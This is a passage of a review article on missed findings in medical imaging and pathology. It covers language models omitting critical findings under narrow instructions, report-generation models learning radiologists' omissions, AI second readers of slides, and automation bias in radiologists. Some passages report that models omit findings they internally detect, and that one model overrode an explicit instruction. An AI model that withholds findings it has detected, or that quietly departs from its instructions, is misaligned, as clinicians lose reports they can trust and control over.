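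The answers also grew longer, averaging 189 characters with one question, 1,046 with three and 1,770 with the open request. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer ("output scope") matters more than the number of questions, because a short answer about a nodule has no room for anything else. This fits the Claude models better than the GPT models, which never mentioned the danger however many questions Shin added. Shin also did not vary length separately, for instance by asking for a long report on the nodule alone, so length may result from the model's approach rather than cause it.

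The developer seemed to matter more than the size of the model. Shin gave the 24 cases to three more powerful systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 never reported the danger under either narrow instruction, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. One of its reports opened with "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then told Claude not to mention other findings or safety concerns, and that doing so would count as failure, but it still reported the danger in 96% of cases.

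The GPT-5 result rests on only 9 usable pairs for the work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction, because the model often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Shin suggests that developers give different weight to following instructions and to safety in training, but only the developers could check this. A hospital cannot assume that a larger or newer model will mention the danger, and would have to test its chosen model with the instruction it plans to give.

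### Did the models merely obey?

Someone who asks for a nodule work-up might reasonably expect to receive only that. Shin replies that people also miss the gorilla because they were told to count the passes, and that an instruction narrows a model's report in much the same way. This is convincing as an account of the danger to patients, because a pneumothorax missing from the report does the same harm whether the reader overlooked it or was following an instruction.

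The parallel with human attention is less convincing. The radiologists who missed the gorilla did not notice it, whereas a model that leaves out a pneumothorax may have detected it, which would make it more like a radiologist who sees a finding and decides not to report it. Shin accepts that the experiments measure only what the models report, and that the mechanism probably differs from the human one.

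The objection is strongest against the instruction to report only the nodule, where the 0% scores show little more than that the models follow an explicit ban. A request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a doctor who noticed a tension pneumothorax while preparing one would be expected to raise the alarm. The scores of 8% to 53% under that request are therefore the better guide to the risk in ordinary use.

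The remedy also depends on whether the model could have reported the finding. If it could, a different instruction may be enough, but if it never detected the finding, the hospital needs a different reader.

### A second model with an open question

Shin tried one such remedy on the 24 written cases. GPT-4o mini prepared a nodule work-up for each case and omitted the critical finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each work-up with the original scan description and instructed it to flag any critical finding the work-up had left out. It identified the missing finding in all 24 cases.

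Sonnet itself left out about half of the dangers when Shin asked it for a work-up in the main experiment. It succeeded as the second reader because it was asked a different question, not because it was a more observant model.

To check that it was not raising an alarm every time, Shin gave it another 24 cases with nothing dangerous in them. It raised a false alert in 3 (12%), or in 4 if one judge's opinion was enough to count. None of the 3 alerts reported an emergency that wasn't there. One was a disagreement with the follow-up advice for the nodule, and two were about reassuring statements missing from the work-up. Even alerts like these take time to review in a busy department.

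With so few cases, the results are compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about 86% and a false-alert rate from 4% to 31%. More importantly, the description already stated the danger in words, so the second model only had to detect that the work-up left it out, which is much easier than finding a pneumothorax in an image.

### From written cases to real scans

Shin's main experiment has the same weakness, among others. A single author built the 64 cases from templates, so they are less varied than 64 independently written cases would be. Allowing for this, GPT-4o's 8% could be anything from 0% to 23%, and Claude Haiku's 53% anything from 33% to 73%. Two of the 12 chest images were duplicates, and two were a labelled drawing and a photograph of equipment rather than X-rays. Removing them did not change the direction of any result.

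GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku scored the answers, although both were also among the models under test. They agreed closely, and Shin checked a sample, but no radiologist scored the answers. The scorers read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so a danger mentioned later would have counted as an omission. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later and had the scorers read each answer in full, the two GPT models reported the danger in 19% to 20% of cases instead of 8% to 9%. The increase suggests that the original figures were too low, though the new ones are still far below 100%. Developers have since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

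Shin also ran a small pilot on real chest X-rays with nothing added. One model reported an enlarged heart when asked to describe the image but left it out when asked to count ribs. The pilot produced no reliable figures, because the judges disagreed about many findings and some models refused to interpret the X-rays.

Research on real scans supports parts of Shin's account, though it did not repeat the comparison of open and narrow instructions. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 difficult cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays, to seven newer systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed. Only two systems identified both the broken thigh bone and the broken kneecap on one X-ray. All seven missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray, so an open-ended check by a second model would probably have helped little there.

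The doctors who graded the answers concluded that the AI stopped searching after the first finding. The pattern looks like satisfaction of search, but the study had no matching X-rays without the first fracture, so the second fractures may just have been harder to see. Sharma and colleagues also chose cases they expected AI to get wrong and did not test any doctors on them, so the failure rate is a poor guide to everyday performance.

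Their study does show that the form of a question can affect whether a system passes. Six of the patients appeared twice, once with a list of possible answers and once without. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the same system passed one version and failed the other. For the patient with the two fractures, four systems passed with the list and two passed without it, and the grader noted that the options had helped.

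An open request can also be too vague. In *ReportQA*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared asking models for a complete report on real scans with asking the same models about one possible finding at a time. On brain CT scans, the Qwen3.5 models they tested did consistently better with separate questions. When the researchers withheld the image, the models' reports described most findings as absent, while their answers to separate questions leaned slightly towards present. Asking for a report seems to make models favour the stock phrases of a normal report.

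Some of the advantage of separate questions may come from hints in the questions, since models answered a fair number correctly without any image. Shi and colleagues also scored the answers against the original radiology reports, so a model got no credit for a finding that the radiologist had left out. Still, the result suggests that Shin's 100% under the open instruction may not be typical of real scans, because asking a model to report everything does not ensure that it checks for everything.

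There is some direct evidence that a model can hold information about a finding and never report it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five openly available models with 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. Two of them detected no cases of pneumothorax, even though a simple statistical test could identify it from the models' internal activity. The researchers attribute the failure partly to a weak internal signal and partly to the models suppressing that signal in their answers.

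### Learning from what radiologists left out

Most models that draft radiology reports learn from old reports, usually treating them as complete. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* by having two radiologists re-read chest X-rays from a widely used collection. The original reports did not mention 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs (11%), 21 of 55 partly collapsed lungs (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). These rates are on the high side because a finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it probable.

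The clinical question may be one reason findings are left out. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which intensive care reports didn't mention an enlarged heart when the doctor had ordered the X-ray to check a tube's position. A model trained on such reports learns to omit an enlarged heart even when the image shows one.

The researchers measured the effect by starting with X-rays whose findings were certain and randomly deleting mentions of those findings from the reports. Suppose 500 of 1,000 X-rays show fluid and the researchers delete 30% of the mentions. The model then learns from 350 reports that mention fluid and 650 that do not, although 150 of those 650 X-rays show it. As the researchers deleted more mentions, models trained in the usual way missed more of the findings in new images.

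Kobayashi and colleagues then changed the training so that a missing mention counted as unknown instead of absent. Training penalises a model for mentioning a finding that is not there, but with incomplete reports nobody can say which X-rays are truly clear. The average penalty on the clear ones can still be worked out indirectly:

(1 − α) × clear = all − α × mentioned

Here α is the share of all X-rays that show the finding, "clear" is the average penalty on X-rays without the finding, "all" is the average penalty on all X-rays, and "mentioned" is the average penalty on X-rays whose reports mention the finding. With this correction, sensitivity stayed at 76% to 77% even with 30% of the mentions deleted.

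The equation holds only if the findings that radiologists mention are typical of all such findings. This is guaranteed when findings are deleted at random, but not when radiologists omit them. On 500 real X-rays that five radiologists had assessed, the correction helped models recover omitted findings overall, though the sample was too small for firm conclusions. It did not help with enlarged hearts, where the mentioned cases differed systematically from the omitted ones. If radiologists leave findings out because of the question they were asked, those omissions will also follow a pattern, and the correction may fail in the cases where a second reader needs it most.

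*Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) attributes some of its model's limits to reports that leave out visible findings that the radiologist thought irrelevant to the patient's history, but it does not test this explanation. Evidence from knee MRI suggests that omission is only part of the problem. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compared labels taken from reports with expert readings of 58 scans and with the output of an image-reading model. The image model's advantage tended to be larger for findings that reports often left out, but the link was weak. Its biggest advantage was for fluid in the joint, which 88% of reports mentioned, often to say that there was none. The reporting radiologists apparently needed to see more fluid than the experts did before they called it abnormal, and a model trained on their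 reports could learn the same threshold.

### Telling the model why the scan was ordered

Newer report-drafting models can also read the clinical indication, the referring doctor's reason for the scan. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines the images with the patient's history and earlier scans. Its developers gave the model extra training on uncommon findings so that it would not favour common ones. That should help with rare findings that reports mention, but repeating a report in training cannot add findings that its author left out.

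*CCD* (2025) tested the effect of adding the indication to the instructions for report-drafting models. Scores for enlarged hearts rose by 6.9 points, while scores for fluid around the lungs and partly collapsed lungs tended to fall. The scores reflect both missed and false findings, so the falls do not prove that the models left more out. The radiologists who wrote the reference reports usually had the indication, so a model that also has it may score higher by matching their choice of what to mention, without detecting anything more in the image.

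In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) varied the patient's history, the wording of the instruction and whether the text matched the image. The models relied mainly on the text even when the image contained the evidence, and irrelevant history could change their answers. A misleading clinical indication could therefore lead an AI reader and a radiologist to the same mistake.

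A draft can still omit findings when the model is not given the indication. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, gave five models the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients without any clinical information, and used same-day CT scans as the reference standard. None of the models reported any of the 10 cases of miliary nodules (tiny spots scattered through both lungs) or the single case of free air in the abdomen. Some of these may not have been visible on the X-ray. Radiologists' reports also did poorly on rare but important findings.

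Longer drafts were not reliably more complete. AIRead, the model with the fewest serious misses, typically wrote 10 words per report. Reviewers found an unacceptable, clinically important miss in 5% of its reports, compared with 17% for a model that typically wrote 275 words and 43% for one that typically wrote 32. The radiologists' own reports, typically 5 words long, had such misses in 14% of cases, though many were written when a strike had increased their workload. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes AIRead.

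## Second reading of pathology slides

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue and cells under a microscope, also work from someone else's written question. A biopsy, a small sample of tissue, arrives with a request form on which the referring doctor has named the suspected disease, such as prostate cancer. The laboratory slices the tissue thinly, stains the slices and mounts them on glass slides, and one patient can have many slides. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) counted at least 14,000 slides in 1,613 cases at three English hospitals, or almost nine per case.

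Many laboratories now scan their slides, but a scanned slide is too large for some AI models to process at once. Developers usually cut it into small square patches, score each one and combine the scores into a result for the slide, as *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2024) explains. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, obtained 17 million patches from 5,423 slides, about 3,100 per slide. A pathologist cannot examine that many areas at high magnification, so has to choose where to look closely. Software can score every patch, but it may miss changes visible only in how tissue is arranged across many patches.

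Unlike someone reading a scan, a pathologist can get more evidence from the same sample. If a group of cells looks doubtful, the pathologist can order deeper slices or a stain that picks out a particular protein, but a pathologist who overlooks the cells has no reason to order either.

### What another pathologist changes

Most slides have a single reader. In *Surgical Pathology Case Reviews Before Sign-Out*, which covers 45 laboratories, a second pathologist reviewed 1,183 of 18,032 cases (6.6%) before the report went out. The main reasons were a difficult diagnosis (46%) and departmental policy (43%). Reviews requested because a diagnosis is difficult won't catch a cancer that the first pathologist confidently called benign, since that pathologist would see no need to ask for help.

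How often a review changes the diagnosis depends on the kind of case. *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* reports changes in 2.9% of skin cases, 1.4% of breast cases, 1.2% of genitourinary cases (which include the prostate) and 0.6% of lung cases. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* cites a study in which expert review changed the finding on whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes in 24% of patients. These rates don't measure how often the first pathologist missed something, because a changed diagnosis can mean that two pathologists saw the same tumour and disagreed about its type, and the reviewer is not always right.

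Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, a guideline from the College of American Pathologists, advise pathologists to set up procedures for reviewing cases. They base this on 52 studies, 40 of them retrospective. For the evidence review they asked, among other questions, whether targeted review finds more errors than random review and whether AI reduces errors. None of their questions was about how reviewers who know the first diagnosis compare with reviewers who do not.

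That comparison matters because a reviewer often receives the first pathologist's conclusion with the slide, so the second reading is not independent. A large cervical screening trial that recorded both kinds of second reading provides some indirect evidence on this.

### Letting software choose where to look

In cervical screening, a trained screener traditionally searches a whole slide for abnormal cells. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared this with an early form of computer assistance. The software scanned each slide and selected 10 or 22 small areas, depending on the system, and an automated microscope showed them to the screener.

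The trial took place in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009, and 48,271 slides had both a manual and an assisted reading. The manual screeners did not know which slides would also have an assisted reading. Each woman's care was based on the worse of her two results. The researchers could then compare how many lesions each method found, counting cancers and precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

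| | Manual reading found it | Manual reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted reading found it | 577 | 31 |
| Assisted reading missed it | 83 | 16 |

Assisted reading found 608 lesions and manual reading found 660, a relative drop in sensitivity of 8% that Kitchener and colleagues had not expected. Assisted reading produced slightly fewer false alarms and let screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day, but the researchers recommended against introducing it.

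If the two methods had missed lesions independently, they would have shared about 7 misses instead of 16. The real number of shared misses was probably well above 16, because most women with two normal results had no further examination. Adding assisted reading to manual reading still had some value, because it found 31 lesions that manual reading had missed, but it also sent 98 more women without such a lesion for examination.

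Two people had already missed each of those 31 lesions. When a screener passed a slide as normal, a colleague gave it a "rapid review" lasting under two minutes, compared with more than five for the first reading. In the manual readings, these reviews changed 176 results from normal to abnormal, so they were worth doing. But another reading from scratch found lesions that both the first reading and the rapid review had missed. This supports independent review, though it does not isolate the effect of knowing the first result, because the assisted reading also used different equipment and had its own rapid review.

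One of the two systems labelled about 22% of its slides as needing no human reading, and the trial sent these straight to rapid review, a quick second look. They included 10 of the 321 lesions found among the system's analysable slides, and rapid review identified none of the 10 as abnormal. This is a poor result for a check meant to catch what the software had set aside, although the number is small and only 2 of the 10 came from routine screening samples.

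### Shown the cells and still missing them

The assisted method was less sensitive than manual reading, but the software had usually shown the screener the abnormal cells that were missed. Kitchener and colleagues reviewed 61 slides on which assisted reading had missed a lesion that manual reading found. In 46, the abnormal cells were in the areas the software had selected, and the screener had misinterpreted or overlooked them. In the other 15, the reviewers saw no abnormality in those areas.

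Reviewers looked more closely at 39 of the misread slides and found several possible reasons for the errors. Nine slides had few cells, six had dense clumps that were hard to interpret, and seven had abnormal cells at the edge of the area on display. In manual reading, screeners overlap neighbouring areas, so a cell at the edge of one view is nearer the centre of the next. They can also compare a doubtful cell with the rest of the slide. The reviewers found no reason for the errors on another nine slides.

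Staff generally found assisted reading more monotonous and did it three to four times as fast, so the trial cannot show how much of the loss came from the narrower view rather than from boredom or haste. It does show that people can miss a finding even when directed to the right place.

Later results have been more favourable. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) describes assisted and manual reading as equally good overall, with results that vary between studies. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, which covered 700,000 women, newer AI-assisted reading found more of the serious lesions than manual reading did. MAVARIC's lower sensitivity may therefore be due to its older equipment.

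### AI after the pathologist

AI can also read a slide after a pathologist has read it unaided. In 2020, Liron Pantanowitz and colleagues reported an early routine use of this for prostate biopsies. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a similar system for breast biopsies, which went into use in December 2019.

Over 16 months, the breast system read 12,031 slides from 5,954 cases. It raised alerts for invasive cancer in 272 cases that pathologists had first called benign, and for earlier changes, confined to the ducts, in 237. Pathologists could go directly to the suspicious spots instead of rereading slides chosen at random. The system had no alerts for other diseases.

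Browning and colleagues tested a commercial program, Paige Prostate, in routine work at English hospitals. In the second-reader phase, pathologists at two hospitals diagnosed 386 cases and locked their reports before seeing the software's result. Under the study's rules, 142 of the cases (37%) then went to adjudication. A third hospital stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and adjudication took too long.

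The process changed 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the cancer's grade, a measure of how aggressive it looks. One report went from benign to cancer, and another from benign to suspicious but not diagnosed as cancer. Five of the 21 changes could have affected the patient's care, for instance by making monitoring an option instead of treatment.

The pathologist had already noticed the tiny area that proved to be the one added cancer. The pathologist leaned towards calling it benign and had considered ordering a special stain, but knew that the software would read the slide next and waited for its result before deciding. The software flagged the area, and the pathologist ordered the stain.

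The software's judgement also contributed less to the grade changes than the total suggests. Disagreement with the software prompted a second human opinion, but in 10 of the 19 changes, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's original grade nor the software's. Browning and colleagues had no comparison group in which pathologists reviewed a similar number of cases without AI, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement required software.

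Judged against the final reports, the software missed two cancers and nine suspicious findings short of cancer in this phase. Nobody knows how many cancers both the software and the pathologists missed, because the reference standard was the report that the pathologist signed after seeing the software's result. This phase had only 65 benign cases, so other pathologists could feasibly have reread them all, with extra stains where needed, to look for shared misses. Waiting for a later biopsy is less informative, because the needle may have missed the tumour the first time.

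According to *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies*, another prostate program reached 96.6% sensitivity and 96.7% specificity at a laboratory in Puerto Rico. Those figures do not show whether pathologists would catch the few cancers it missed.

Overlap matters even more if a laboratory uses the software to decide which samples a person sees. *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection* tested Paige Prostate on 1,876 biopsy samples at Yale. The software classified 589 (31%) as suspicious or too unlike its training data to judge. If pathologists had examined only those, the other 1,287 would have had no human reader.

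*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes a prostate program that missed no tumours in its external test. However, the program has no dedicated output for three findings that can be important: cancer growing inside the ducts, a sieve-like growth pattern, and tissue changes from earlier treatment.

### Tumours and tissue that do not belong

A program trained to choose between two diagnoses may pick one even when both are wrong. Dippel and colleagues describe an experiment by Dolezal and colleagues with a program that distinguished two types of lung cancer and estimated the certainty of each diagnosis. When the researchers gave it slides of other cancers, it assigned 21.5% of them to one of the two lung cancer types with high confidence.

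In another experiment, researchers trained programs to tell normal lymph nodes from nodes containing breast cancer. They then tested whether the programs could recognise that a lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system itself, was neither. The best program scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measures of uncertainty therefore help, but they would still miss many unfamiliar tumours.

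A pathologist and an AI program could both mistake a tumour that has spread to the lung from another organ for a lung cancer. The pathologist may trust a request form that mentions lung cancer, and a program limited to lung cancers cannot give the right answer.

During processing, a fragment of one patient's tissue can end up on another patient's slide. A pathologist may recognise the stray fragment because it lies apart from the rest of the tissue or comes from the wrong organ. A program that scores patches one at a time lacks that context, so it could flag a healthy patient's slide because a stray fragment contains cancer.

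Laboratories can check for contamination separately. *PathOrchestra* (2025) describes a general pathology model trained to detect contamination using 497 contaminated patches and 4,638 clean ones. Its developers also gave it separate tasks for folds, bubbles and blurred areas. But normal colon from one patient can look just like normal colon from another, so checking individual patches cannot find every stray fragment. Confirming whose tissue a fragment is may require going back to the original sample.

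### Learning what is common

Training a program on every disease is impractical because many are too rare to provide enough examples. In the stomach and colon biopsies that Dippel and colleagues studied, ten common findings accounted for about 90% of cases. The remaining 10% contained 56 diseases, including many cancers. The researchers therefore trained a detector on the common findings and had it flag anything that looked different.

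"Common" here includes ordinary stomach inflammation and benign polyps as well as normal tissue. The detector would not be expected to flag a common disease that a pathologist had overlooked, so a laboratory would need another program to catch it.

The best version used a method called outlier exposure. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish patches of common stomach or colon findings from patches of other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver, which served as stand-ins for rare diseases. They first removed stand-ins that looked too similar to the common patches, since muscle and connective tissue appear in many organs. They hoped the network would also distinguish a rare stomach cancer it had never seen from the common findings.

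The network scores each patch of a new slide from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong with the stand-ins. The slide's score is the average of the top 10% of its patch scores, and the laboratory sets the threshold for an alert. The program can also colour suspicious areas on the image to show the pathologist where to look, but it doesn't identify the disease.

This design should make the detector good at noticing prostate tissue on a colon slide, because it trained on that contrast. But a tiny fragment might not raise the average enough to trigger an alert. The researchers tested flaws such as pen marks and blurring, which raised the scores less than real disease did, but this does not show how the detector would handle stray tissue.

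Overall, the detector scored 0.95 for stomach biopsies and 0.91 for colon biopsies. These figures are the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen slide with an uncommon disease above a randomly chosen slide with common findings. On slides from a second hospital, which used a different scanner, it scored 0.95 and 0.86. The researchers had excluded that hospital's slides with pronounced tears, so this test was somewhat easier than routine work.

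The scores look less impressive when converted into false alert rates. The percentages below are based on the share of cases that the researchers say the detector could safely clear.

| Uncommon findings detected | False alerts, stomach | False alerts, colon | False alerts, colon, without two hard-to-see conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 96% | 78% |
| 99% | 48% | 95% | 51% |
| 95% | 27% | 62% | 15% |

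The two conditions in the last column are a harmless brown discoloration of the colon and a bacterial infection that shows only as a thin fuzzy line on the surface and usually requires a special stain. The detector also did poorly on two forms of colitis that pathologists find hard to see on an ordinary slide.

If 100 of 1,000 stomach biopsies showed an uncommon disease, the detector at the 95% setting would flag 95 of them and about 244 of the other 900. Pathologists would have to reconsider 339 cases, and they would probably already have made the diagnosis in most of the 95 true alerts. Dippel and colleagues did not measure how many alerts would reveal something the pathologist had missed.

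The researchers suggest that the detector could eventually clear some cases without a pathologist. *AI in medicine*, an announcement from LMU, the Munich university involved, puts the share at a quarter to a third. The stomach result supports that figure, but for colon biopsies the detector could clear only 4% of cases without missing an uncommon finding, or 22% if the two hard conditions are excluded. Each organ had only 100 slides with uncommon findings, so even a detector that caught all 100 could still miss about 3 in 100 in practice. The researchers also chose the alert level using those same slides.

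The slides' labels came from the original clinical reports, so the detector could have learned to repeat pathologists' omissions, much as report-drafting models can learn to repeat radiologists' omissions. The labels could also have inflated the count of false alerts. If a pathologist had missed a small lymphoma and reported ordinary inflammation, the researchers would have counted the detector's alert as false, even though a second reader is meant to catch such omissions. Rereading a sample of the slides counted as false alerts would show how many contained findings that the pathologist had missed.

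## How seeing the AI's output changes what the reader misses

A radiologist and an AI program that read separately miss some of the same cancers because those cancers are hard for both to detect. They can share more misses once the radiologist sees the program's output, even if neither has become worse at reading alone. Suppose the program misses a faint cancer in the left breast that the radiologist would have found alone. If the program marks a harmless spot in the right breast, the radiologist may examine that spot, dismiss it and finish before reaching the cancer. If it marks nothing, the radiologist may take that as an all-clear and search less carefully, or may see the cancer but decide that it is probably harmless.

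A doctor can also influence the AI's output. A detector that receives only the image isn't affected by the doctor's opinion, but a language model that receives that opinion along with the case may repeat it and leave out the same findings. The doctor may then mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with marks from commercial AI software. The researchers deliberately included many of the software's errors: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 false alarms in healthy women. In the other mammograms, the software had detected 26 cancers and cleared 6 healthy women.

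| Share of women the median reader would call back | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose cancer the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women with a false alarm from the software | 79% | 61% |

A typical reader working alone found about ten of the 14 cancers the software missed, but only five or six with the software's output on the screen. The number of cancers both missed therefore rose from about four to eight or nine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but ten readers and 14 cancers are too few to measure the size of the fall precisely.

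With the software's output, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had missed, but also fewer healthy women, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. The unaided round always came first, so other changes between the rounds could also account for some of the drop. General reluctance probably doesn't explain all of it, because recalls fell by 32 points among the women with missed cancers and by 18 among the healthy women.

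Low scores may also have reassured readers about spots that the software did mark. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so many marks carried low scores. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it unaided. Only two did when the screen showed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have helped here, but a low score on a real cancer could also lead readers not to recall the woman.

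### Looking less or judging differently

The eye-tracking results suggest that reduced searching is only part of the explanation. On the cancers that the software missed, readers paused to look at a spot 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of about one pause in a 30-second reading. Such a small change is unlikely to have nearly halved detection by itself, unless the lost pauses were mostly at the cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. Correct marks did not change how readers looked at the images.

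Readers may also have seen some of the cancers and judged them differently. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the computer's mark was wrong. They had noticed the mass, so a more thorough search would not have helped. The same laboratory has found this effect in some but not all of its experiments.

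AI marks can narrow a radiologist's search and still improve accuracy. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without it, but spent longer on the area of the cancer, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4. Their overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Sensitivity rose from 82% to 87%, though this difference could be due to chance.

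The radiologists took about as long to reach the cancer with AI as without it. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) suggests that this was because the marks appeared only when a radiologist clicked a button. The radiologists may have searched as usual first, then turned to the marked areas.

Radiologists' average sensitivity can improve when they see the software's output, even if they miss more of the cancers that the software also misses. Suppose that software marks 85 of 100 cancers and that seeing its output lowers radiologists' sensitivity on the other 15 by 32 points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists then miss about 5 more of those 15. If the marks raise their sensitivity on the 85 by 6 points, they find about 5 more of those, and their average sensitivity hardly changes. But the software also missed the 5 lost cancers, so they become shared misses. If the radiologists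 had recorded their own findings before seeing the output, the pair could have kept those 5 in addition to the 5 gained.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found a similar trade-off in 2012 with computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier name for software that marks suspicious spots. According to Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, people using CAD spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest less completely. Their improvement on marked targets was roughly offset by their decline on unmarked ones.

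Ordinary screening might shift this balance again. In an editorial on the study by Gommers and colleagues, Jeremy Wolfe noted that people miss more when what they are looking for is rare, as cancer is in screening. Marks also do not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, found that readers who saw boxes around suspicious areas reached the abnormality sooner but took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

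### Correct prompts and other abnormalities

A correct mark can fail to help readers find abnormalities elsewhere in the image. Berbaum and Caldwell tested this in 2007 by repeating the added-nodule experiment with a simulated perfect detector. The detector marked every added nodule on 57 chest X-rays for 16 observers, with no false alarms.

Observers reported more of the nodules than in an earlier experiment without prompts. But their accuracy for the other abnormalities still fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when a nodule was present, and the researchers detected no difference between this satisfaction of search effect and the earlier one. Observers also seemed more reluctant to report other abnormalities than in the earlier experiment, which the researchers thought might mean they searched less. This gives hospitals that use a nodule detector a reason to show the detector's marks only after the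 radiologist has searched the whole image.

Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about liver scans. Six radiologists read CT scans of 277 patients with bowel cancer, looking for metastases (tumours that have spread from the original cancer). In some sessions they had to report every abnormal spot in the liver, including harmless cysts, and in others only suspected metastases. They did each task with and without software that marked liver abnormalities of any kind.

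| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report every spot: sensitivity for metastases | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Report every spot: specificity | 82.8% | 83.9% |
| Report every spot: median time | 38 s | 30 s |
| Report only suspected metastases: sensitivity | 62.5% | 66.8% |
| Report only suspected metastases: specificity | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Report only suspected metastases: median time | 18 s | 17 s |

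AI raised sensitivity only in sessions where the radiologists reported only suspected metastases. Yoon and colleagues suggest that satisfaction of search had lowered sensitivity in those sessions, with radiologists overlooking other metastases after finding an obvious one. They suggest that the AI's marks offset this by drawing attention to the metastases that would have been missed.

The study did not test that explanation directly, since it did not compare matched scans with and without an obvious metastasis. The narrower instruction is at least as likely a cause. It lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as a stricter reporting threshold would. The readers also spent less than half as long on each scan.

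The results can still be reconciled with those of Berbaum and Caldwell, because the liver software marked the same kind of abnormality that radiologists were at risk of missing, whereas the nodule prompts helped only with nodules. But asking radiologists to report every spot achieved about the same sensitivity as giving them AI with the narrower instruction, though it took about 20 seconds longer per scan and produced more false alarms.

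The table also does not separate the metastases that the software marked from those it missed, so it cannot show whether radiologists became worse at finding the unmarked ones. The software missed 29% of all metastases and more than half of those between 5 and 9 mm. Its manufacturer funded the study, and the radiologist who set the reference standard consulted the software's output, which may have favoured the software.

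### Experience, confidence and colleagues

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in software that advises doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded the suspicion level of mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's grade. The first ten of these supposed AI grades were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

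| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not prevent it. The figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the radiologists did not also read without AI for comparison, and the correct suggestions may have raised their scores. The experiment also tested how they graded mammograms, not whether they missed findings. In a Milan study mentioned in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

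Software can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays of 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial products. None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, some radiologists did worse with some products because of extra false alarms. Yet four of the five radiologists felt more confident with AI, and three worked faster, saving 6 to 17 seconds per case.

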